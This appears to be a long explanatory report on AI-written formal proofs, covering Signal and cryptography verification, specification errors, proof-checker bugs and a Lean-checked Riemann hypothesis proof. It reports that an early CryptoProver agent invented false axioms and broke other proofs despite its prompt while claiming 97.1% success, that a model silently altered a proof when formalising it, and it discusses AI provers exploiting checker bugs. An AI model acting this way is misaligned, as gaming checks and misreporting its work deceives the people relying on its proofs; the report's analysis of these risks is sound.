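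The theorems state that messages stay confidential, that the participants are who they claim to be, and that the protocol limits the damage from certain break-ins. They concern libsignal as compiled for Linux on the ARM processors common in phones. According to Tom's Hardware, the work went roughly as follows:

1. People defined the scope and wrote instructions for different types of agent.
2. Agents wrote Lean definitions of the processor's instructions and of how a Linux process behaves.
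3. People and agents wrote specifications of the cryptography, and agents produced about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the reasoning behind the protocol.
4. Agents wrote another 5.3 million lines to show that the compiled code does what these specifications require.

ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that experts reviewed every specification and that the agents marked about 1% of the codebase for people to recheck. The whole process took four weeks. Most of the effort went into specifications rather than proofs, and DeepMind's researchers concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove".

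About 26,000 lines, containing the specifications and the description of the machine, have to be right for the proof to mean what it should. That is only 0.4% of the Lean code, but three times the length of seL4's entire C code.

The team also tested whether the specifications distinguish secure code from insecure code. They put two long-fixed bugs back into a copy of Signal's code, and in both cases the system proved that the faulty version was insecure. This is better evidence than failing to find a proof of security, which might only mean that the agents weren't good enough. It shows that the specifications rule out these two bugs, but not that they rule out every bug that matters.

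The proof covers a particular build of libsignal and assumes that the low-level cryptographic functions behave as described. It doesn't cover other apps' versions of the protocol or the rest of the Signal app, which could contain code that copies messages before encrypting them. Some press reports exaggerated the result. Tom's Hardware called it a "complete" proof that Signal is safe, and ETV Bharat's headline extended it to WhatsApp.

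The DeepMind researchers said that Signal's own earlier verification work had made theirs faster, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. Some of that earlier work came from Cryspen, which proved properties of SPQR, a new component that protects conversations against future quantum computers. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* says these proofs run again whenever Signal's engineers change the code. Cryspen's proofs cover only the core of SPQR, so DeepMind's proof was still a large advance.

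DeepMind did not disclose what the project cost, and Signal paid nothing for it. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* reports that Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, told Wired there is "a long distance to go" before the method works for all software.

### A cryptographic library for $467

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes CryptoProver, an AI system that verified the Rust library curve25519-dalek in half a day for less than $500. The same task had taken three people five months. The library does calculations with points on a particular curve, and Signal uses it as one of its building blocks. Inc. Russia reported the numbers correctly but mistakenly said that the tool had verified the Signal protocol itself.

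Verus, which relies on an SMT solver, checked the proofs. CryptoProver received the library's code, the conditions that its public functions must satisfy, and definitions and facts about the underlying arithmetic. For example, one function compresses a point into a short encoding. Its public condition defines the correct encoding, and the supplied facts concern the addition and multiplication of large numbers. The agent, Claude Fable 5, had to find and prove the intermediate statements that connect the two. It finished in 11.4 hours, and using the model cost $466.99.

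If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, as assumed above for the Lean FRO, the 15 person-months of manual work cost about $310,000, or 670 times CryptoProver's price. This ratio greatly overstates the saving, because the developers who did the work by hand also had to decide what the public functions should guarantee and how to define the mathematics, and CryptoProver was given the results. Its price also excludes the work of building it.

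An early version of the agent shows why that work was necessary. The team removed the 1,178 proofs from the verified library, and the agent spent 52 hours and $1,452 trying to replace them. It reported success on 97.1%. An audit then found that 11 of its proofs relied on axioms it had made up, ten of which were false, and that five other proofs had broken proofs elsewhere in the library. The prompt had forbidden both. A program enforced only one rule, that the agent could not change the statements it had to prove, and that rule held throughout.

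Sun and colleagues noticed that the false axioms appeared in long sessions, where the agent had to keep rereading its own earlier work. In fresh sessions, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for a total of $45. The team therefore restarted sessions more often and added automatic checks, including one that rejects any new axiom and one that stops the agent from looking up the original proof in the project's version history.

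CryptoProver also verified an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher against a specification that people had written from the published standard. Nobody had verified this implementation before, so the model's training data can't have included a proof of it. CryptoProver's proof covers the general version of the code but not the faster versions that use vector instructions.

DeepMind's proof assumes that low-level cryptography is correct. The curve25519-dalek proof doesn't establish this on its own, because it is a Verus proof about Rust source code, while DeepMind's is a Lean proof about compiled ARM code. To combine them, somebody would have to show that the compiler preserved the properties proved in Verus, and that those properties are the ones the Lean proof assumes.

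### Comparing the costs

| Project | Code | Property | Time and reported cost | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 lines of C | The C code meets its specification | 20 person-years | All of it |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly, verified after compilation | The kernel keeps its invariants, and certain commands give the right output | 102 days | Plan, layers, specifications, long prompts |
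| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 entry points in 123 libraries | No crashes under stated conditions | No figures in press reports | People had written the fuzz tests earlier |
| AlphaProof Code | Compiled libsignal | Confidentiality, authentication, limited damage from break-ins | Four weeks; cost undisclosed | Scope, review of all specifications, earlier proofs |
| CryptoProver | curve25519-dalek, in Rust | Public functions return the right results | 11.4 hours; $467 | Public conditions, definitions, basic facts |

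The table doesn't rank the projects, because each covers something the others leave out. CryptoProver's reported cost is by far the lowest, but its task was also the most precisely prepared. The xv6 project comes closest to a fair comparison with earlier work, because it includes the design of the method and covers a whole kernel.

The proof of xv6 has 1,600,000 lines for 6,657 lines of code, or about 240 to one. That is ten times the ratio for seL4, even though the xv6 proof took far less labour. People who write proofs by hand try to keep them short because every line takes them time. An agent has little reason to do this. The Fermat proof, for example, contains many duplicated statements.

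The xv6 proof is also longer because it follows the code instruction by instruction, and because its 1.6 million lines include proofs about the shell and other programs, whose code isn't counted in the 6,657 lines. Proofs in Verus can be short because the solver fills in many steps without writing them down, so a shorter Verus proof doesn't necessarily mean less work for the computer.

Line counts can therefore greatly overstate how much work AI saves. The seL4 team wrote about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year. At that rate, the 1.6 million lines of the xv6 proof would have taken 160 person-years, but no human team would have written that many. A human team would have looked for a shorter argument or settled for a theorem about the C code.

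The cost of an AI proof depends more on how many attempts fail and how long people spend on the plan and specifications than on the proof's length in lines. Length still affects how long the proof takes to check and how much an agent may have to repair when the code changes.

### What outsiders have checked

Most of the evidence so far comes from the teams that did the work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich published their whole proof along with the exact version of xv6, so anyone with enough computing power can check it with Rocq. They also ported the proof to Lean, which reduces the risk that a bug in Rocq let a mistake through. Sun and colleagues released CryptoProver and records of its runs, and Sun has since joined &Truth, a start-up that has raised $70 million to sell automated verification. DeepMind is releasing its specifications and proofs. Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, praised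 the project but did not describe a separate review.

Rerunning the checker can confirm a proof, but someone also has to read the theorem and the definitions behind it. For xv6, that includes the memory and device models, and for Signal it includes all 26,000 trusted lines.

One programmer fuzzed a verified Lean version of zlib. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports no memory errors in the program's own code in 105 million runs. The fuzzing did find two bugs, both in parts that the proofs didn't cover. One was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on.

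Similarly, according to Inc. Russia, the testing company Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification, then found more defects in the verified code with its own tests. Antithesis sells an alternative to proof. The article doesn't say whether the defects contradicted the theorems or involved behavior the theorems didn't cover.

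## How do we know the right thing was proved?

Checking a proof by computer, however carefully, doesn't show that the specification is what anybody wanted. This problem arises even for a task as simple as sorting a list.

### A sorting function that loses the list

Suppose somebody asks for a function that sorts whole numbers in ascending order, and an AI system delivers this Dafny program:

```
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (t: seq<int>)
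  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |t| ==> t[i] <= t[j]
{
  return [];
}
```

The postcondition requires that no entry of the output t is larger than a later one. The function ignores its input and returns an empty list. Dafny accepts this, because an empty list has no two entries in the wrong order.

The obvious repairs don't work either. If the output must have the same length as the input, the function can return a list of zeros. If it must also contain the same values, the function can turn 3, 3, 1 into 1, 1, 3. The missing condition is that the output is a rearrangement of the input, in which each value occurs as often as before:

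```
  ensures multiset(t) == multiset(s)
```

A multiset is a collection that counts repeats but ignores order. For whole numbers, only one list now meets both conditions, because the smallest number has to come first, then the next smallest, and so on. The same specification wouldn't fully determine the result for staff records sorted by age, because two people aged 40 could appear in either order. If the list was alphabetical before, the user may expect it to stay alphabetical within each age, and somebody has to add that requirement to the specification.

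Even the full specification for sorting whole numbers covers only the result, so a program that tried every possible order until it found a sorted one would meet it. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, so checking a billion a second could take 77 years. A program could also meet the specification and still print the list for anyone to read.

A program can also leak information more slowly, through its running time. Insertion sort, a simple textbook method, needs 999 comparisons for a list of 1,000 numbers that is already sorted and 499,500 for one in reverse order, so anyone who measures the running time learns something about the list's original order. To rule this out, the specification has to compare two runs, for example by requiring that any two lists of the same length take the same number of steps. Preconditions and postconditions about a single run can't express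 this.

### Four ways to prove the wrong thing

A specification is too weak if it allows results that nobody wants, such as the empty list above.

A program meets its specification vacuously on any input that fails the precondition. Suppose a sorting function only has to handle lists without repeats, and the programmer writes the precondition that s[i] ≠ s[j] for all positions i and j, forgetting to exclude the case i = j. No entry differs from itself, so only the empty list meets the precondition, and the function could do anything to other lists and still meet its specification.

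A specification can also mistranslate the intention. Suppose someone asks for names in alphabetical order, but the specification orders them by the numbers computers use for characters, which place all capital letters before all lowercase ones. The specification is precise and a program can meet it, but that program will put "Zoe" before "adam".

Finally, a proof can rely on a wrong model of the world even when the specification expresses the intention exactly. A proof about sorting may assume that nothing else changes the list while the function runs. If another task adds an entry halfway through, the program fails even though the theorem is still true.

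Worked examples can expose a specification that is too weak, vacuous or mistranslated, because a person usually knows the right answer for a given input. To expose a wrong model of the machine, somebody also has to run the examples on the real machine.

### An audit of 161 specifications

CLEVER, the collection of short Lean tasks mentioned in the third section, has 161 problems. For each one, an AI system has to turn an English description into a Lean specification and prove it equivalent to a human-written reference specification. It then has to write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* describes an audit of the whole benchmark using three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The audit found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of the 161 problems. CLEVER's developers reviewed each finding and accepted them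 all.

In 48 of the 80 problems, the mistake had to do with how Lean expresses things. The most common one, in 15 problems, was to write "and" where "implies" was meant. Take a function that should return the square root of n if n isn't negative. The condition should be

n ≥ 0 → the result is correct

If the author writes ∧ instead of →, the specification requires every n to be non-negative, including −5. No program can meet it.

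Another 12 problems lacked brackets. Lean parses A ∧ B → C as (A ∧ B) → C. If the intended meaning was A ∧ (B → C), where A requires the output to have the right length, a program can avoid condition C by returning an output of the wrong length. In 21 problems, the reference was based on a misreading of the English description.

Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed problems. There were 81 of these, counting one with a faulty helper definition. Claude proved a program correct against 34 of them, GPT-5.4 against 33 and Kimi against 24. In 17 of the 81, the mistake made the specification weaker. Claude succeeded on 13 of those, compared with 21 of the other 64. A weak specification is easy to meet, so a successful proof offers the least reassurance when the specification may accept incorrect programs.

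Comparing the reference specification with a newly written one worked better. GPT-5.4 and Kimi together flagged 77 of the 81 flawed problems. The auditors had not used either model's results to decide which problems were flawed. An earlier study that tested the specifications on automatically generated inputs had flagged 18 problems in the benchmark.

An independent second specification is therefore a useful but imperfect check. In 13 problems, the reference and the agents' versions differed although both were reasonable readings of the English. Descriptions are often ambiguous. One asks for dates in the format mm-dd-yyyy without making clear whether 3-5-2026 is acceptable. In three other cases, an agent's version contained the same mistake as the reference, so the equivalence proof succeeded.

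Two equivalence proofs succeeded for no good reason at all. CLEVER defines two specifications P and Q as equivalent if

∀f: (∀x: P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x: Q(f, x))

where f is a program and x an input. If no program can meet P and no program can meet Q, both sides are false for every f, and the formula is true even if P and Q have nothing to do with each other. Comparing P and Q separately for every input would prevent this. So would requiring a program that provably meets each specification.

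The one-in-two error rate doesn't carry over to specifications for real products. Those usually get more scrutiny than benchmark problems, but they are also much longer. CLEVER's problems each concern a single function, and people who knew Lean still got half of them wrong.

### Testing a specification

If comparing specifications is unreliable, researchers can instead test each one on examples. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, using 164 problems from HumanEval, the collection of Python exercises that CLEVER also draws on. Six models wrote specifications in Rocq. An AI prover then tried to prove that each specification accepts known correct pairs of inputs and outputs, an average of 756 per problem. The team also broke the correct programs by changing operators, and collected ten wrong outputs per problem. A specification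 failed if the prover could show that it accepted any of the wrong outputs.

One exercise is to sort only the entries at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, and leave the others where they are. The list 9, 1, 5, 2, 8, 7, 4 should become 2, 1, 5, 4, 8, 7, 9. The specification has three conditions:

- The output is a rearrangement of the input.
- Entries at the other positions stay the same.
- Entries at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on are in ascending order.

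Suppose a model omits the condition about the other positions. The specification still accepts every correct output, so tests with correct outputs can't reveal the omission. But a broken program might sort the whole list and return 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9. The incomplete specification wrongly accepts this output because 1, 5 and 9 are in ascending order, so testing with it reveals the omission.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 46 of its 164 specifications (28%) passing all tests. GPT-5 had 25 and Claude 4.5 Opus 24. These counts are a poor measure of the specifications' quality, because even of the 164 that experts had written and reviewed, only 50 passed the tests with correct outputs. Most failures probably came from the prover, which had to prove hundreds of small theorems for each problem. Yang and colleagues treat a failed proof as inconclusive.

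In the CLEVER audit, by contrast, Claude wrote at least one specification judged valid for 159 of the 161 problems. The audit's models were newer and could compile and revise their work, whereas 36 of Gemini's specifications in the Rocq study didn't compile. The standard also differed, because AI agents judged validity in the audit and the auditors inspected Claude's work. The true figure for simple functions is probably much closer to the audit's, but neither study measured it directly.

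No specification that passed the tests with correct outputs was found to accept a wrong one. This is encouraging, but ten wrong outputs per problem is a small sample. The prover also didn't attempt a proof when it predicted that the specification would reject a wrong output, so it may have missed some weak specifications.

### The Navier–Stokes proof and its translation

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that it does not. A fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. About 10,000 agents found the proof after 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise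 it in Lean.

According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, mathematicians are confident the result is correct because Lean checked it, but people still have to confirm that the Lean statement is the intended one. The theorem also applies only to a model of fluids. The equations treat a fluid as infinitely divisible, but real fluids consist of molecules, so the singularity in the equations does not occur in water.

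OpenAI published a proof in ordinary mathematical prose along with the Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that the Lean proof is no evidence for the prose, because the two differ. They illustrate how this can happen with the claim that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for all x ≥ −1

GPT-6 Astra was given a wrong proof, which factors the left-hand side as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked to write it in Lean. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model used the correct one without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and has a valid formal proof, but the original argument is still wrong.

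Two estimates in OpenAI's paper don't match the Lean code. One concerns the equation Nφ = F, where F is a known smooth function of two variables, φ is the unknown function, and N measures the rate of change in a fixed direction. The paper bounds φ and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of F, but the Lean theorem needs m + 5, which makes it weaker.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up an infinite sum. Both break F into waves, one for each pair k of whole numbers. Taking m derivatives can multiply a wave by about |k|^m, and solving the equation can multiply it by another factor of |k|. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, each wave starts with a size of at most a constant times |k|^−(m+4), which leaves

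|k|^m · |k| · |k|^−(m+4) = |k|^−3

The number of pairs at a distance of about r from zero grows in proportion to r. Together they contribute about r · r^−3 = r^−2, which has a finite sum over r. The Lean proof uses an extra derivative, so its waves shrink like |k|^−4 and the sum converges faster. On this rough calculation, the stronger estimate in the prose also holds, so the mismatch does not suggest a mistake.

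The other estimate bounds a term that involves the pressure. The Lean version contains a quantity that doesn't appear in the prose, and its proof is different, avoiding a theorem the prose cites from the literature. The Lean version is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and not just at almost every moment.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the prose proof is wrong. Once experts have read the Lean statement, people can rely on it to know whether the equations can produce a singularity, but anyone who wants to understand the argument or reuse one of its lemmas still has to check the prose as they would in any other paper.

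AI systems can help with this check. When asked about each of the two estimates, GPT-6 Astra described the mismatch in just over three minutes. But the question already included where to look, and confirming its answers by hand took a lot of work.

### Can translation be made reliable?

Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that no AI system can translate mathematics faithfully in all cases. In their example, a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then defines r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If no such n exists, r does not exist either, and the remark is meaningless.

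Lean may accept the remark anyway. A common way to write "the smallest number in this set" in Lean gives 0 if the set is empty. For example, the equation x + y = n always has the solution x = n and y = 0, so no suitable n exists. Lean then sets n to 0 and r to 1, and accepts the proof. To avoid this in every case, a translator would have to decide whether n exists, which is impossible in general, even for a machine that could determine whether any given program eventually stops.

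This result concerns the hardest cases, and it applies to human translators too. A careful translator can require a proof that n exists before continuing. This would exclude every meaningless sentence of this kind, though it would sometimes exclude a meaningful one as well. The default values are a more practical concern. Four of CLEVER's reference specifications were wrong because Lean returned a default value for a list entry that did not exist.

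A project at Meta shows how badly a translation can go. In spring 2026 the company announced that its AI system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. As Bastounis and colleagues recount, Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy, who examined them, could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the proved part of an algebraic geometry book consisted of results already in Mathlib. Meta had relied mostly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

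*Unit* (2026) proposes giving the prose and formal proofs matching structures, so that a reader can compare them piece by piece more easily. Each lemma in the prose should correspond to a lemma with the same name in the formal proof, and wherever the prose cites a lemma, the formal proof should use it. The paper presents this as a way to organise the evidence, not as a test of whether a translation is faithful.

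For most software, nobody needs to read a prose version of the proof, so the Navier–Stokes mismatch would hardly matter. Mistakes like those in Meta's project would be serious, because they were in the statements themselves.

### Agreeing on the statement in advance

One precaution is to fix the theorem statement before anyone tries to prove it. In Lean, people do this with a challenge file, which contains the statement and a placeholder for the proof. *Comparator*, a tool for judging Lean proofs, then checks submissions against this file. *Lean Eval* uses *Comparator* to score a whole benchmark.

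However, a mistake in an official statement affects everyone who uses it. In December 2025, Jason Rute recommended challenge files to the Lean community and said that a collection of Lean statements of the Millennium problems came close to what he had in mind. He also warned that the statement to be proved could itself be wrong. A few days later, somebody was claiming a Navier–Stokes proof based on that collection, and Tomas Skrivan told the Lean community that he thought the collection's statement of the problem was wrong. He pointed out that a solution's time T was a real number. If T is how long the solution lasts, this is a serious mistake, because every real number is finite and a positive answer to the prize problem needs a solution that lasts forever.

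A library update could also change what a theorem means without changing its text, by changing a definition the theorem uses. Lean Eval's maintainers check that their statements compile under two versions of Lean, but not that they mean the same thing in both.

It helps to build statements from definitions already in a library. Lean already has definitions of "sorted" and "is a rearrangement of", which many people have used and proved theorems about. A specification of sorting that uses them leaves little to check, whereas any home-made definition could contain a mistake. If a library already contains the whole statement, a tool can compare the new theorem with it directly. This works better for famous theorems than for software, because nearly every program needs new definitions.

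The main theorem, together with all the definitions it depends on, should also be short enough for people to read. For sorting, two lines are enough, but the trusted part of the Signal proof is about 26,000 lines long, and no single reader can be expected to notice every mistake in it.

### Who chooses the specification?

Secure program synthesis aims for a proof P that the software S satisfies the specification φ:

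P ⊢ (S ⊨ φ)

A computer can check such a proof, but somebody has to choose φ. Suppose a company orders a program for handling expenses, and φ must specify whether managers may approve their own claims. Either rule gives a consistent φ, and an AI system could prove a program correct under either one. The engineers and the finance department may well disagree about the rule, and better provers won't resolve that, so somebody with authority over the company's money has to decide.

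An AI system can suggest a φ by studying existing code, but it may turn bugs into requirements. If an old sorting function drops repeated entries, a tool could infer that no value should occur twice in the output, and then prove that the new version has the same fault. A safer approach is to show people unusual behaviour and ask whether they want it. For instance, a tool could show a user the input 3, 3, 1 and let them choose between the outputs 1, 3 and 1, 3, 3. Most people can make that choice without knowing any logic. Mike Dodds of Galois is setting up an organisation to work on this problem.

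How hard it is to say what correct behaviour means depends heavily on the program. It is fairly clear for a compression library, much less clear for a video-call app, and even less clear if the specification φ has to rule out harm in the physical world.

Proofs of narrow properties can also create false confidence. The company Symbolic Software reported serious vulnerabilities in libcrux, a cryptographic library with formal proofs. The proofs covered other properties, so they didn't rule out these vulnerabilities. A customer who sees only the word "verified" can't know this, so suppliers should publish the theorem in plain language and list what it leaves out.

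Still, an incomplete specification can be very valuable. A proof that a program never writes outside its allotted memory rules out every buffer overflow within the model, including ones no attacker has thought of yet. The proof doesn't require anyone to define what the program is for, which is why Anthropic and Theorem could cover so many libraries. Half of the sorting specification is useful too. If a payroll program is only known to rearrange its list, it might print the names in the wrong order, but it would never drop an employee or change a salary.

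## Can the proof checker be trusted?

Even if people have formalized exactly the theorem they wanted, they still depend on a program to check its proof. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid disproof of a famous conjecture, and so did a separately written checker. In November, mathematicians used a larger set of checkers to confirm an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though nobody yet fully understands the proof.

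### What the kernel checks

The kernel checks only the finished proof that the tactics produce. Here is a very short one:

```
axiom shortcut : ∀ a b : Nat, a = b

theorem two_is_three : 2 = 3 := shortcut 2 3

#print axioms two_is_three
-- depends on axioms: [shortcut]
```

The kernel takes the statement called "shortcut", substitutes 2 for a and 3 for b, and gets 2 = 3. This matches the theorem, so the kernel accepts the proof, regardless of who wrote the file.

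The theorem is false, but the kernel checked the proof correctly. The first line adds a false axiom, and any statement follows from a contradiction. The command "#print axioms" reveals this by listing every axiom the theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three: two statements that imply each other are equal, one can choose an element from any non-empty collection, and equivalent objects can be treated as equal. The list also shows whether the proof uses "sorry", which marks an unfinished step, or a shortcut that proves a calculation by running compiled code instead of using the kernel.

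An extra axiom may be legitimate if it stands for an important earlier result that is too hard to formalise. But Jason Rute told the Lean community that every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

### Other parts that can fail

A clean list of axioms means little if the program that printed it is wrong. The rules of Lean's logic could allow a contradiction, or the kernel could apply them incorrectly. The kernel is also a compiled program, so a faulty compiler or a memory error could in principle make it accept a proof it should reject.

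The build process is easier to attack. Lean runs the author's tactics while it compiles a file, and a malicious tactic can interfere with the kernel if both run in the same process. People who check a proof from an untrusted source therefore build it on an isolated machine and export the finished proof as plain data. A separate program then checks the export without running any of the author's code. *Comparator* follows this approach. An independent kernel written in another language gives some protection against a faulty compiler and bugs in Lean's own kernel.

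Flaws outside the kernel matter too. Trail of Bits produced a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean displayed the blue ticks that mark a checked proof because of a flaw in a function outside the kernel that cuts pieces out of text. The company found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review.

### The kernel bug of summer 2026

The Collatz conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance and without any "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

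The disproof exploited a soundness bug, a mistake that lets a checker accept a proof of something false. According to the Lean developers' postmortem, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of a plain contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix within an hour and published a new release the same day.

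The kernel had skipped a check on one kind of definition. This was a programming mistake, not a contradiction in Lean's logic. An earlier stage of Lean would normally have caught the problem, but authors can bypass it. Checking an export did not help either, because the bug also affected *Comparator*.

The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent kernel. Nanoda performed the check that Lean had skipped, but an unrelated bug let the disproof through. That bug had been reported and fixed a week before the Lean one, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, although he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, had the same bug as Lean because its developer had copied that part of the design.

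A week earlier, Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's release notes describe it as less serious because exploiting it required running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, where simpler ways to cheat already existed. According to Lean, the August release contained 12 corrections and precautions for the kernel. Five of them fixed soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz disproof. Two of those five bugs could also make *Comparator* give a wrong result when it was used without an outside kernel.

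Like Lean, Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out.

### An author that searches for acceptance

A kernel can have such bugs for years without doing harm, as long as its users are honest. Suppose that one wrong proof in a million triggers a bug and is accepted. A mathematician who submits ten wrong proofs in a career has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting at least one accepted, while an AI system that tries ten million has a better than 99.99% chance.

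The real difference is probably larger, because an AI system doesn't have to try proofs at random. If it learns from the checker's verdict, as AlphaProof did, training will reinforce any exploit it finds. Exploits offer the biggest shortcut on hard theorems, where a valid proof may take millions of lines and one that exploits a bug may fit on a page. If the theorem is false, it has no valid proof, so any accepted proof must exploit a mistake somewhere.

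This also weakens the usual argument for a second kernel. If two kernels each let through one wrong proof in a million, and their bugs are unrelated, only one in a trillion gets past both by accident. But an author who knows a bug in each can deliberately write one proof that exploits both.

So far there is little evidence that AI systems exploit bugs in proof checkers unprompted. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer who reviewed the July fix, wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) dismisses apparent examples as publicity stunts. However, the early version of CryptoProver's agent invented false axioms although its prompt forbade this. An agent that takes shortcuts against instructions might also use a kernel bug it found, and newer models are better at finding such bugs.

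### More kernels, verified kernels and deliberate attacks

Lean's developers now host 36 checkers in a public collection, the Lean Kernel Arena. These provide somewhat less protection than their number suggests, since kernels that borrow from each other can share bugs, as lean4lean's case shows. But each independent kernel forces an attacker to find another bug and exploit it in the same proof. The developers are also simplifying the logic kernels must implement, so that new kernels are easier to write correctly.

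Breitner considers verified checkers the real solution. In the summer of 2026 he began work on con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. Con-ron is another verified checker. The proofs about both checkers rest on set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Some outside assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency.

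A checker that rejected everything would also be sound, so people have to try the checker on valid proofs to see whether it is useful. The soundness proof itself has to be checked with another checker, which could have a bug. But for a false theorem to get through, there would have to be a mistake in con-leche and a bug in the other checker that happened to hide it. The compiler and processor used to run con-leche still have to be trusted.

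The third reply is to attack the checker on purpose, which AI has made much easier. Hulin and Trail of Bits both found their bugs with general-purpose models. According to Breitner, Lean had gone many years with very few soundness bugs before a short spike in 2026. Once a bug is fixed and people update their checkers, a dishonest prover can no longer use it. But nobody knows how many bugs are left, and the Trail of Bits flaw was still present after the August corrections because those concerned the kernel. Searching for bugs can't show that none remain, but verifying a checker can show this for the checker's own code.

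### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is defined by the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

when the real part of the complex number s is greater than 1, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to other values of s. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all other zeros have real part 1/2. If so, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close to its expected value as it possibly can.

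On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. In the note he also claims a generalised version, but only for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ...

Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean". According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, the questions are whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

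The statement was already in Mathlib, and Alpöge had not written it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes it as part of an earlier project. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, s is not a trivial zero and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes s = 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean has to assign one. Experts also read the definitions.

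Andrew Sutherland at MIT ran many of the other checks and kept a public log, while Lean users set up a *Comparator* run. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) gives a detailed account of the position on 22 November:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| Search for "sorry", new axioms and ways around the kernel | None found |
| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Lean's three standard axioms |
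| Rebuild in isolation from the network | Identical export |
| Compare the theorems with the intended statements | Match, in two separate tools |
| Run Lean's own kernel on each file | All accepted |
| Run nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron | All accepted |
| Run Lean's own kernel on the full export | Still running |
| Complete the kernel stages of *Comparator* on the main proof | Still running |

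The export is over 61 billion bytes long, according to Enter.co, and the isolated rebuild reproduced every byte. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo compiled the files and listed the axioms separately. IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo* reports that nanoda accepted 1,484,729 declarations in his check.

Lean4lean reached its computation limit on five files but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. Some checkers from a newer version of Lean couldn't read the older export, but none of them rejected the proof.

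The Lean and Mathlib communities declared their "full confidence" in the proof on 21 November, one day after its release. Their statement on the Lean community blog, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export. But Sutherland's log still listed the official kernel's run on the export as unfinished the next day, so the statement may refer to the file-by-file run instead. Xataka reports that all the kernels accepted the proof, but doesn't give separate results for the two unfinished runs.

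They would add little to the case for the proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* argues that the proof can be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs at once. Roughly that happened with two checkers in July, so the argument isn't conclusive by itself. But a false proof here would have had to get past Lean's kernel after the summer's corrections, nanoda, and two checkers with soundness proofs. Sutherland put the chance that something is wrong at "approximately zero".

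Mathematicians had one reason to be stricter with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis than with the Collatz disproof. They already expected the hypothesis to be true, so a bad proof would not have raised suspicion by reaching a surprising conclusion.

### A proof that nobody understands

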